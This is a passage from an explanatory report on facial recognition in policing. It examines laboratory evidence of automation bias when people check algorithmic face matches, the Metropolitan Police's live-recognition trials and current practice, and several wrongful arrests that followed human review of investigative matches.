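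Howard and colleagues measured the influence of such a verdict by showing volunteers invented ones. They gave 376 people a paper survey of twelve difficult pairs of faces, plus some celebrity faces to check that they understood the task. They analysed 343 responses after excluding people who got the celebrities wrong. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or from another human. The labels were unrelated to the truth, and for each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other.

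| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label shifted the volunteers' criterion, meaning they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the faces were already labeled that way. Differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance, so volunteers were apparently still comparing the faces as well as before. It made no difference whether they believed a computer or a person had supplied the label, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than distrusted computers (8%).

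The first two rows are the useful comparison for live recognition, because an alert always means "same person". The label added about six wrong acceptances per 100 false matches. The effect is modest, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. But the volunteers had no particular reason to believe the labels, which were wrong half the time. A reviewer whose system has been right in 99 of its last 100 alerts has much more reason to defer to it.

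Carragher and Hancock tested people with more trustworthy systems. In five experiments, online volunteers judged 84 pairs of photographs without help, then another 84 with a simulated system's verdicts. Half of the pairs showed different people. The researchers based the verdicts on a real algorithm, but it made no errors on these photographs, so they added some. In most of the experiments, they told volunteers exactly how accurate the system was.

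| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Gives a verdict and a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Makes more errors | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Makes errors that are easy to spot | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Makes errors that are hard to spot | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Is little better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

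An accurate system improved people's results by seven to ten percentage points, yet every group that worked with one did worse than the system would have done alone, mainly because people overruled it when it was right. In the first row, the system was wrong about two of the 84 pairs and the average person about 14. At most two of those 14 errors could have been copied from the system, so the average person must have rejected about a dozen correct verdicts.

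People also failed to correct some of the system's mistakes. The fourth row is the most troubling result for anyone who relies on human review to catch obvious errors. It covers mistakes on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock predicted that volunteers would correct these mistakes and so beat the system, but the volunteers did not, and their accuracy on those pairs fell when they saw the system's wrong verdict.

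The last row is more encouraging, because a system barely better than guessing did not make people less accurate. This held when the experiment was repeated with volunteers who knew only that the system would be right on "most" trials. People evidently noticed that its advice was poor. They had plenty of chances to notice because it was wrong almost half the time, but people working with a good system would have few.

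A follow-up experiment suggests that people who trust a recognition system benefit more from its help overall but catch fewer of its errors. Its 160 volunteers worked with a simulated system that was right about 95% of the pairs, and their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The 130 who had said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more than the 30 who had not. Each person also saw two pairs that the system got wrong, and the trusting group judged an average of 1.06 of them correctly, compared with 1.33 for the others. Two errors per person are too few for firm conclusions, especially with only 30 people in the smaller group.

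The same experiment showed that a person working with a system can sometimes outperform the system alone. Of the 160 volunteers, 37 beat the system's 95% accuracy, including 15 who made no mistakes. They tended to be good at comparing faces even without help. But the photographs were easier to compare than intended, so fewer people might beat the system on difficult pairs.

These volunteers were members of the public who were paid a few pounds or dollars for a short session. Police reviewers have more at stake and more practice. They may take more care, but practice with a reliable system could also make them more inclined to follow it.

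### Rare errors and little time

Most laboratory tests contain as many false pairs as true ones, but a reviewer who handled every London alert from January to August 2026 would have seen only 13 false matches, about one in 180 alerts.

People tend to miss more false pairs when false pairs are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger (2014) in which participants missed about 25% of false pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Even a tenth is nearly twenty times London's share of errors.

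Mueller and colleagues tested how well people match faces with and without help from a face recognition system. They assembled 160 pairs of male faces that reflected London's ethnic mix, and 16 of the pairs showed different people. Volunteers judged each pair first without help and then with the output of a real algorithm, which was right every time. The output was a similarity score in one experiment with 54 volunteers, and only "match" or "mismatch" in another with 56.

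Both kinds of output improved sensitivity by about the same amount, but no volunteer matched the algorithm's perfect accuracy. Within the first 40 pairs, the volunteers who saw only a verdict also became more willing to answer "same". Those who saw scores shifted less. They also adjusted their confidence to the score, changing their minds less when it was close to the threshold, while the verdict-only group gained as much confidence on borderline cases as on clear ones.

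Mueller and colleagues recommend on this evidence that systems always show users the score. The case is weaker than it looks because their algorithm never made a mistake, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps anyone catch a false match. The two groups also came from consecutive experiments, without random assignment between them. Carragher and Hancock, who did include errors, found no significant benefit from adding a score.

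When almost every match is true, reviewers who want to be right as often as possible have good reason to lean toward answering "same". But their job is to catch the false matches, and this habit can make them miss those. This is one way automation bias can arise even when reviewers are not lazy.

Time pressure is the other difference between the laboratory and the street. None of these researchers set a deadline for individual pairs. Most of Edakoth's volunteers finished twelve pairs within ten minutes, an average of up to 50 seconds per pair. The online volunteers chose to work much faster. Carragher and Hancock's took about 18 minutes over 170 pairs, roughly six seconds each, and Mueller's made 324 judgments in 22 minutes, or about one every four seconds. The online results may therefore be closer to those of hurried street reviews than the lack of a deadline suggests.

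Fysh and Bindemann found in 2017 that imposed deadlines reduce accuracy. Howard and colleagues expect that time pressure would also make the software's false matches harder to catch, but they did not test this. In all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people became more inclined to answer "same" in the second half of the session, including those who never received help from a system. The sessions lasted less than 20 minutes on average, while a police deployment can last hours.

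### Scores and criminal records

Reviewers often see other information besides the two faces and the system's match decision. A live alert may include stored information about the person on the watchlist, and an investigative search may return a score and a police record for each candidate.

Stewart and Kukucka tested both kinds of information on 149 online volunteers, who acted as facial examiners. Each volunteer saw a surveillance picture from a real criminal case beside three candidates whom software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the person in the picture. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time, and the third as having served in the US Coast Guard.

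The scores changed how similar people thought each face was to the person in the picture. On a seven-point scale, the candidate with a score of 98 received an average similarity rating of 4.21, and the one with a score of 84 received 3.20. But the scores had no visible effect on whom people chose. Of the 110 volunteers who identified someone, about a third picked each candidate.

The biographical details affected the choice. Of the 84 people who identified someone in that task, 51% picked the candidate with the criminal past, 26% picked the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% picked the one from the Coast Guard.

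A quarter of the volunteers picked a man with a perfect alibi, which suggests that many were not reading closely. The attention check supports this, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept them because there were so many. They argue that inattention would weaken the effects, so the true influence of a score or a record may be larger than the study measured.

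The two tasks are also hard to compare because the faces in the task with scores were all White and those in the task with biographies were all Black, while most of the volunteers were White. People generally find faces of other ethnic groups harder to compare, and they rely more on other information when they are uncertain. The experiment therefore cannot show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. It also cannot show how either affects the recognition of true matches, because the lists contained none.

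The overall rate of false identifications may matter more than either comparison. When shown three wrong candidates, 74% of volunteers in one task and 57% in the other identified an innocent man. The candidates did not look much like the person in the picture. Only one of the six scored above the middle of the similarity scale. A search of millions of faces would usually find closer lookalikes.

This sort of influence affects professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of computer searches before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list, and were more likely to declare it a match whether or not it was one.

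### One reviewer and 100,000 passers-by

Edakoth's volunteers caught most false matches, while Carragher and Hancock's lowered the accuracy of the system they were checking. Both results are possible because a reviewer who rejects false matches will usually reject some true ones too, and the total number of errors can rise or fall depending on how many of each there are.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist. Suppose one reviewer checks every alert and accepts 67% of the true matches and either 8.5% or 21% of the false ones.

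| Watchlist and review | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Share of accepted matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 images, no review | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 18,000 images, reviewer accepts 8.5% of false matches | 11.9 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 18,000 images, reviewer accepts 21% of false matches | 11.9 | 3.7 | 76% |
| 1,800 images, no review | 17.8 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1,800 images, reviewer accepts 8.5% of false matches | 11.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
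| 1,800 images, reviewer accepts 21% of false matches | 11.9 | 0.4 | 97% |

With the long list, the reviewer clearly helps. Officers would wrongly approach between one and four people instead of 17 or 18, but would miss about six listed people whom the software had found. The total of these two errors falls from 17.5 to between seven and ten.

With the short list, there are fewer than two wrongful approaches to prevent, and the reviewer still prevents most of them. But the reviewer also rejects correct matches for the same six listed people, so wrong decisions rise from about two to about six. The share of accepted matches that are correct rises from 91% to at least 97%, so anyone who judges the reviewer by that measure may not notice the missed people.

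The break-even point follows from the same figures. If *F* is the number of false alerts and *T* the number of true ones, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when

(1 − *A*)*F* > (1 − *H*)*T*.

With *H* at 67% and *A* at 21%, this requires more than 29% of alerts to be false. The calculation treats a wrongful stop and a missed person as equally bad, which few people would accept. Someone who thinks a wrongful stop is much worse would want a reviewer even if a smaller share of alerts were false, while someone looking for a dangerous fugitive might want one only if the share were larger.

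The example is only an illustration, because the volunteers' rates come from a different task. Their photographs were sharp and posed, which made them easier to compare than street images. But their true pairs were among the hardest that the software could still match, so 67% is probably too low for ordinary alerts. Police reviewers may also have training, and they know that the software has reported a match, which makes them more likely to accept it, whether it is true or false.

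The false matches in the example would also be harder to catch than any in the experiment. One false alert per 5,700 people, with 18,000 images on the list, means about one false match in 100 million comparisons. The strictest band in the experiment stopped at one in a million, because the researchers did not have enough photographs to find closer lookalikes. They expect reviewers to do even worse with those.

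Working reviewers can perform very differently from these volunteers. At the rates for the strictest band, reviewing London's 2,372 alerts from January to August 2026 would have meant rejecting about 780 correct alerts to catch ten false ones. London's reviewers instead accepted at least 99% of the true matches, if the force counted every rejected alert as false, as the College of Policing's definitions require.

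Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many false matches such leniency could let through. A person with the volunteers' sensitivity in the strictest band, 1.24, who accepted 99% of true matches would also accept about 86% of false ones. To accept 99% of true matches and still catch three-quarters of the false ones, a reviewer would need a sensitivity of about 3. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers averaged about 2.5 at best, even with an accurate system helping them. London's reviewers may do better, particularly if most of their true matches are easy, but they see too few false alerts for anyone to measure their sensitivity.

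## What do officers do when a live alert reaches them?

Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police tested live recognition in ten operations to look for people who were actually wanted. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, studied the last six. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes software and procedures that the force has since replaced. But they followed individual alerts from the camera to the end of the stop, so their study shows how officers reached decisions that police statistics record only as totals.

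### Forty-two alerts in 2018 and 2019

The researchers sat with the officers who reviewed alerts in the control room, which was often a van. They also spoke to the teams on the street, attended briefings and debriefings, and read the force's documents. The system produced 46 alerts. The researchers excluded three that came before the street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match, which left 42.

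| Deployments | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, match correct | Stopped, match wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June and July 2018 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Soho, December 2018 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford, January and February 2019 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Officers judged 26 of the 42 matches credible enough to act on. They stopped 22 people, and identity checks showed that 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist.

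Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), a news report in Police Professional, gives a harsher figure for the system's error rate, 81%, and adds that the force attacked the study. That percentage counts as an error every match that officers did not confirm, including the 20 cases where they rejected the match or lost the person in the crowd. Most of the rejected matches were probably wrong. In two of them, the software had matched a passer-by with someone of the other sex.

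Officers acted on the first seven of the 42 alerts, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by with a much older woman. In all, they rejected 16 of the remaining 35. Fussey and Murray attribute the change to the officers' growing confidence in their own judgment.

The briefings may have contributed to the slow start. Officers heard at every briefing that an alert was not proof of identity, but at one they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Even if true, that claim did not show how often alerts were wrong.

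### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray observed a "presumption to intervene", in which officers leaned towards stopping people while the match was still in doubt. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes this as a form of automation bias. That may be partly right, but officers did not simply defer to the software, since they rejected 38% of its matches. The way officers shared the work also made a stop more likely.

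Reviewers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street before deciding whether the match was right. This was sensible, because the person was walking away. But every time they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the reviewers later decided the match was wrong. It was not always clear whether a message meant "watch this person" or "stop this person".

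In Romford, officers on the street also carried phone-sized devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. The devices had no threshold, so they also showed weaker matches. On at least five occasions during the second Romford deployment, officers with these devices were the ones who decided to stop someone. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop a person, but they often overruled a decision not to. Two of the five stops were correct and three were wrong.

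The force had intended the devices to provide a second check. In practice, either control room staff or officers on the street could start a stop, and neither group could reliably prevent one. The volunteers described earlier, working on the closest lookalikes, accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. If two such reviewers judged independently and one acceptance was enough, they would let through 38% of false matches and 89% of true ones. If both had to accept, the figures would be 4% and 45%. The Romford arrangement was closer to requiring only one acceptance. Control room reviewers also adopted a rule that officers should intervene if the reviewers disagreed.

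In two of the eight correct matches, the same arrangement allowed officers to catch a wanted person whom they would have let go if they had waited for the control room and followed its decision. In Romford, officers arrested a wanted person after the control room had rejected the match. In Soho, one reviewer rejected a match because of an apparent age difference, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who was wanted. The laboratory finding that reviewers reject true matches as well as false ones seems to hold in live use.

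### Seconds to decide

At Stratford, officers stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. Anyone who set off an alert reached them within seconds, so the reviewers had almost no time to compare the faces. Placing officers further away gave the reviewers more time, but made it easier to lose track of the person.

Equipment failures further reduced the time officers had to check a match. During one alert in Soho, the radio and tablets were not working, so the officer reviewing the match ran after the person himself. It was the wrong person, and colleagues who later compared the two pictures without time pressure found important differences between the faces.

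When the tablets failed, street teams had to rely on spoken descriptions, which could fit many people. On the coldest day of the winter, one team was looking for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. The second Stratford deployment produced only one alert in ten hours, and reviewers accepted it even though it was wrong. This single case cannot show whether long periods of boredom make officers more likely to act, but Fussey and Murray suggest measuring that effect.

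A stop in Romford shows how these pressures could affect the person flagged. Five plainclothes officers, acting on an alert sent to their handheld devices, surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room judged the match not credible, but the stop had already begun. One of the researchers, who was standing nearby, describes the boy as visibly distressed. An identity check confirmed that he was not the person on the list.

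### What has changed since the trials

The trials used a threshold of 0.55, and the force now uses 0.64. Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts. Only three of those 37 alerts scored above 0.64, and all three were correct. If the scores mean the same on the current software, which is doubtful, today's threshold would have prevented all nine wrongful stops in Soho and Romford. It would also have missed five of the eight people the system correctly identified.

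The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy in September 2024. Engagement officers now judge each match and decide what to do, with an operator in support (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The High Court upheld the new policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

This settles who has the final say, which was unclear in Romford, and gives the decision to officers on the street, who were the most inclined to intervene during the trials. They can compare the picture with the person in front of them, which staff in the control room cannot do. But they also have the least time and the strongest practical reason to act before the person leaves.

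The larger change is in how accurate alerts are. Every eligible alert at Stratford in 2018 was wrong, whereas about 99.5% of London's alerts are now correct. An officer who leans towards stopping the person flagged will therefore usually be right. But in the rare cases when the software flags the wrong person, the officer has much less reason to suspect a mistake than the Romford teams did.

### Ten people falsely flagged

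According to the Metropolitan Police, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in London in the year to September 2025. They spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes and arrested none of the ten. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025, again without an arrest.

At best, reviewers recognised four of the ten mistakes and prevented four stops. But officers can also fail to stop someone because they lose sight of the person or are busy with somebody else, and those cases would not be evidence that the review works.

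Even if reviewers did catch all four, the sample is too small to measure their skill precisely. Four out of ten is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere between 12% and 74%. Review would prevent about one in eight wrongful stops at the lower end of that range and about three in four at the upper end.

A comparison with the trials does not suggest that reviewers have improved. If all 16 matches rejected in 2018 and 2019 were false, and the four people lost in the crowd are excluded, officers stopped 14 of 30 falsely matched people (47%). In the later year they stopped six of ten (60%). The difference could easily be chance, and the later false matches were probably closer lookalikes because the threshold was higher. Still, the fall in wrongful stops per alert seems to come from the software producing fewer false matches.

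The ten cases don't show how many correct alerts officers wrongly dismiss, which would be just as informative. Computer Weekly reports that in 2021 Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens recommended a broader measure to a House of Lords committee. They wanted police to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, users decide against a tool's advice. In the trials, that share was 38%, counting only the alerts on which nobody acted. A similar figure for today's engagement officers would be hard to interpret without knowing which rejected matches were correct, but it would at least show whether officers ever disagree with the software.

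### When a conversation becomes a detention

Police respond to concerns about false alerts by saying that a match only leads an officer to consider speaking to the person, as the Metropolitan Police's *Sex offender identified during Met Police Live Facial Recognition operation* explains. During the trials, officers had a script for these conversations. They were to explain that the person had set off an alert and ask for a name to check whether the alert was accurate.

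The outcomes partly support this answer. According to the BBC, police made 962 arrests after live recognition deployments in the year to September 2025. More than half of that year's 2,077 alerts therefore ended without an arrest, although nearly all were correct. Many people are on the watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do, and officers may only need to check that they are complying. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a case in Victoria where officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions.

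Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024, police stopped him near London Bridge station as he was going home from a shift in Croydon. Ball (2026) reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that officers told him he was a wanted man. When he asked what he was wanted for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out".

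The police were holding Thompson because the system had mistaken him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The stop lasted about half an hour. Ball writes that Thompson satisfied the officers with photographs of his passport on his phone, while Computer Weekly reports that they kept demanding fingerprints after he had shown them several identity documents.

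Brothers can look very alike, so the software's mistake and the officers' initial interest are not surprising. The more serious failure was that the officers continued the stop after noticing that the match might be wrong. A human check is meant to catch such errors, but Thompson was left to prove that he was someone else. If the officers had looked up the case behind the watchlist entry, they would presumably have found him named as the victim.

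Officers in the trials could use a mobile fingerprint scanner if someone did not produce identification. When people refused, as happened in Romford, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station for further checks. A person who knows this may not feel free to end the conversation, even if it begins politely. In a 2025 paper cited by Computer Weekly, the academics Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, and that without such suspicion people do not have to answer an officer's questions.

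The force paid Thompson a settlement, and he withdrew the part of his claim that concerned the stop and the policy in force at the time. He was stopped before the year in which officers spoke to six falsely flagged people for less than five minutes each. Those short stops may reflect better practice since then. They may also have been easier cases, in which the person readily produced identification or looked less like the face on the list. Thompson's case shows that the lack of an arrest does not mean a false alert did little harm.

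### The roofer and the watchlist

In October 2025, police arrested Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer, as he walked past a live recognition van in Harlesden, north-west London. Starkey (2026) reports in GB News's *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* that officers accused him of stealing £300 worth of furniture from Ikea eight months earlier. According to Big Brother Watch, they held him for 24 hours. Magistrates acquitted him in 2026, after it emerged that he had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft.

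It is likely that the police had wrongly put McMahon on the watchlist as the thief and that the live cameras then recognised him correctly, although headlines described this as a mistake by the cameras.

The force's reply supports this, because a spokesman asked about the arrest talked about investigative searches and not live cameras. Such a search could have compared footage of the thief with police photographs and suggested McMahon as a match. Officers could then have added his photograph to the watchlist, and months later the live camera would have matched him with his own photograph.

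Reuters reports that London's watchlist consists mainly of custody photographs and that pictures taken from CCTV are not accurate enough to use, so the thief's image from the shop was probably not on the list. A mix-up with another named suspect does not fit the facts well either, because McMahon's identity documents should have exposed the error, as Thompson's eventually did. If the entry was under McMahon's own name, however, proving his identity would only have confirmed the match.

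This is an inference, and it assumes that the police already had a photograph of him. The court papers are consistent with it, as they show officers relying on a resemblance between McMahon and the man in the footage, including similar facial features, a slim build, the same glasses and similar white shoes. McMahon replied that the thief was thinner and walked differently.

If the inference is right, comparing faces could not have revealed this kind of watchlist mistake. The officers in Harlesden would have needed to question the evidence for putting McMahon on the list, or check where he had been on a particular day in February, and neither is easy to do in the street.

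The observers of the trials had already seen officers stop people who were correctly matched to out-of-date watchlist entries. In Romford, officers stopped a man whose case the courts had dealt with, and let him go. In Soho, they stopped someone, found that the person was wanted for a lesser offence, and made an arrest.

The case also shows how narrow the force's best-known claim is. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads its work on facial recognition, told Reuters that "there's never been an arrest on the back of a false alert". Big Brother Watch replies that facial recognition has already led to false arrests in London. Both statements can be true in McMahon's case. If he was the person pictured on the list, the alert was correct under the police definition, so his arrest does not contradict Chiswick's claim and may even be counted as a success in the statistics.

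Taken literally, "never" is also wrong if it includes the trials. The first alert in Soho on 17 December 2018 was a false match, but officers arrested the person they stopped after checks showed that the person was wanted for something else, an offence that would not have qualified for the watchlist. The arrest may well have been justified.

After McMahon's acquittal, Big Brother Watch called on the police to reveal how many innocent people they had put on watchlists. The number of false alerts does not measure this, because an innocent person listed under their own name and photograph produces a correct alert.

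## Why have people been wrongly arrested after a person checked the match?

Investigative searches have led police to arrest people who were far from the crime, and in the best-documented cases someone had checked the match first. This happened even though police have far more time to check a match from an investigative search than from a live alert. They can look at the faces again, question witnesses and find out where the suspect was.

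### Angela Lipps and the bank fraud in Fargo

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army ID to take thousands of dollars in a bank fraud in North Dakota. Police in Fargo used face recognition to identify the woman in the surveillance videos as Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, according to charging documents cited in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

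Two police departments handled the match. West Fargo police ran the search on Clearview AI, a commercial system with more than 60 billion images collected from websites and social media. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, described the result as a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps" and said his own department then investigated further without AI.

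Zibolski says the match was not the only evidence behind the warrant but that he cannot discuss the rest, according to the legal information site FindLaw. It is therefore unclear whether the further steps tested the match or just repeated the same comparison. If officers compared the video with more photographs of Lipps, for example, they would only have confirmed the resemblance the software had already found. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest.

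The Tennessee grandmother's bank records could have prevented her wrongful arrest. Gall (2026), in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*, reports that a defence lawyer found purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, the records placed her more than 1,200 miles away. The investigators were working on a bank fraud, so they presumably knew how to request such records.

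Reports of her time in jail range from five months to nearly six. *Attorney outlines potential lawsuit plans after AI led to Fargo Police's arrest* (Ballweber) dates the arrest to July 2025, and FindLaw dates the dismissal of the case to Christmas Eve, so she spent at most 176 days in custody. MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026) gives "more than five months", which fits any arrest date before 24 July. The "nearly six months" figure fits only an arrest in the first days of July. She spent most of that time in jail before her transfer to North Dakota at the end of October.

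Zibolski said in March 2026 that the investigation was still open and that prosecutors could bring the charges again. The department's interim chief, Travis Stefonowicz, has since told A&E Crime + Investigation that "our initial investigation could have been more complete".

### Jalil Richardson and the stolen car

On 2 April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park. When he tried to register it, he learned it was stolen. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that a deputy from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used face recognition to look for the seller, and that the software returned Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match.

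The buyer and the buyer's brother, who had also been at the sale, then viewed photographic line-ups at separate times, and both picked out Richardson. Prosecutors told Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, that the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US police need for an arrest, and a judge agreed.

None of the published accounts mentions anyone checking where Richardson had been on 2 April. He was at work, 400 miles away, and his timesheets showed it. His lawyer tried for months to present them before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026.

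The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor, since both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. But Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that an officer gave the couple the 85% score as the reason for the charge. Even if the office is right, all the evidence it has described concerns what the seller looked like.

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that Richardson was jailed for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, or 86 altogether. Several other reports say "over 50 days", which covers only Florida. Richardson says the arrest cost him his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

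### Alvi Choudhury and the burglary in Milton Keynes

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that software had matched his police photograph with CCTV footage of the burglar. The force defended the arrest, saying officers had made their own visual assessment after the match.

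Choudhury's description of the footage makes that assessment hard to understand. He says the man in it looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair, while Choudhury has a beard. The beard and skin colour prove little, since a man can grow a beard between a burglary and an arrest, and lighting changes the apparent colour of skin. The differences in age and nose shape are harder to explain. If his description is right, what the officers could see in the two pictures should have stopped them from arresting him. They could also have asked him where he was on the day of the burglary before deciding to arrest him.

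Police probably held him for between nine and ten hours. Eastern Eye reports nearly ten and Big Brother Watch reports nine.

The police had Choudhury's photograph because of another mistaken arrest, in 2021. An innocent person who enters the database in this way becomes a possible result in every later search. Similarly, in 2023 different police forces used face recognition to pick out Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose case comes next, as a suspect in two unrelated incidents.

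Eastern Eye also gives figures that the Home Office left out of its summary of tests on the database's algorithm. The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for White ones. On those figures, a search for someone who is not in the database is about a hundred times as likely to return an innocent person if the face is Asian as if it is White. That may help explain why the software suggested Choudhury, but it does not explain why the officers who looked at the pictures agreed.

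### Why a line-up tends to repeat the match

The fullest account of how a check can fail comes from Dillon's lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach and the officers involved. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that represents Dillon, gives this account in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's restaurant with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. The complaint alleges that a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these pictures, or others no better, through face recognition and reported "a 93% match on facial features" between the man and Dillon. Dillon was a commercial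 crabber in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

Several facts then counted against the match:

- Dillon told the investigating officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer.
- Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

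The officer himself had asked for the plate search. It was weak evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, but it didn't depend on his face.

A colleague showed the manager six photographs more than two months after the incident. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had also said the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles from the restaurant. The complaint alleges that the officer's warrant application included her identification and the 93% score, but left out the phone call, the plate search and her remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. The complaint puts the gap at 69 days, but the dates it gives are 59 days apart.

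The ACLU argues that the line-up could not confirm the match because the officers had built it around the match. If the culprit is not in the database, or the software misses him, the search returns innocent people who look like him. Officers then place the chosen candidate among "fillers", photographs of other people who resemble the candidate. Officers don't choose the fillers for looking like the culprit, so the fillers will usually look less like him than the candidate does. A good memory of the culprit may therefore lead a witness to choose the innocent candidate.

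A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his appearance, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him in a way unrelated to his appearance, such as a tip about who owned the car, but 40% of the time if he is a lookalike found by software. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 (60/10) for a suspect found through the tip and by 1.5 (60/40) for one found by software. If the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up, it rises to about 86% for the first suspect and 60% for the second.

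| How police found the suspect | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|
| A lead unrelated to appearance | 86% | 97% |
| A face search | 60% | 69% |

The last figure is still too generous, because it is correct only if the witnesses' mistakes were independent. If Richardson looked enough like the seller for the buyer to confuse them, the buyer's brother was likely to confuse them too.

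Even an unbiased officer who takes a second look at the faces can confirm a wrong match, because the software chose the face for its resemblance to the suspect's. An officer who already knows the software's answer is also open to automation bias. In two of the cases that the ACLU lists, those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer's visual confirmation took the place of a line-up. Parks spent ten days in jail although he had been miles from the crime.

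In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU counts, a witness chose the wrong person from a photographic line-up. The mistake recurs, but we can't work out from this list how often witnesses make it, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, the police may drop the lead, and the case never becomes a wrongful arrest. A line-up can therefore still be useful for ruling someone out.

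Police can follow a rule against arrest on a match alone and still arrest the wrong person. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of Dillon's case that he would probably throw out an officer who offered him only a face recognition result, and that there had "better be a lot more". In Richardson's case, Waters's own officers had two identifications as well as the match. Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, officers were to rely on the agency's "own identity determination". The ACLU objects that an officer could reasonably think a line-up counts as one.

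Timesheets, bank records and license plate searches are better tests of a match than comparing the faces by eye, because they can contradict the match even when the two faces look alike. They can also be wrong, but for different reasons than the software.

### The right face and the wrong man

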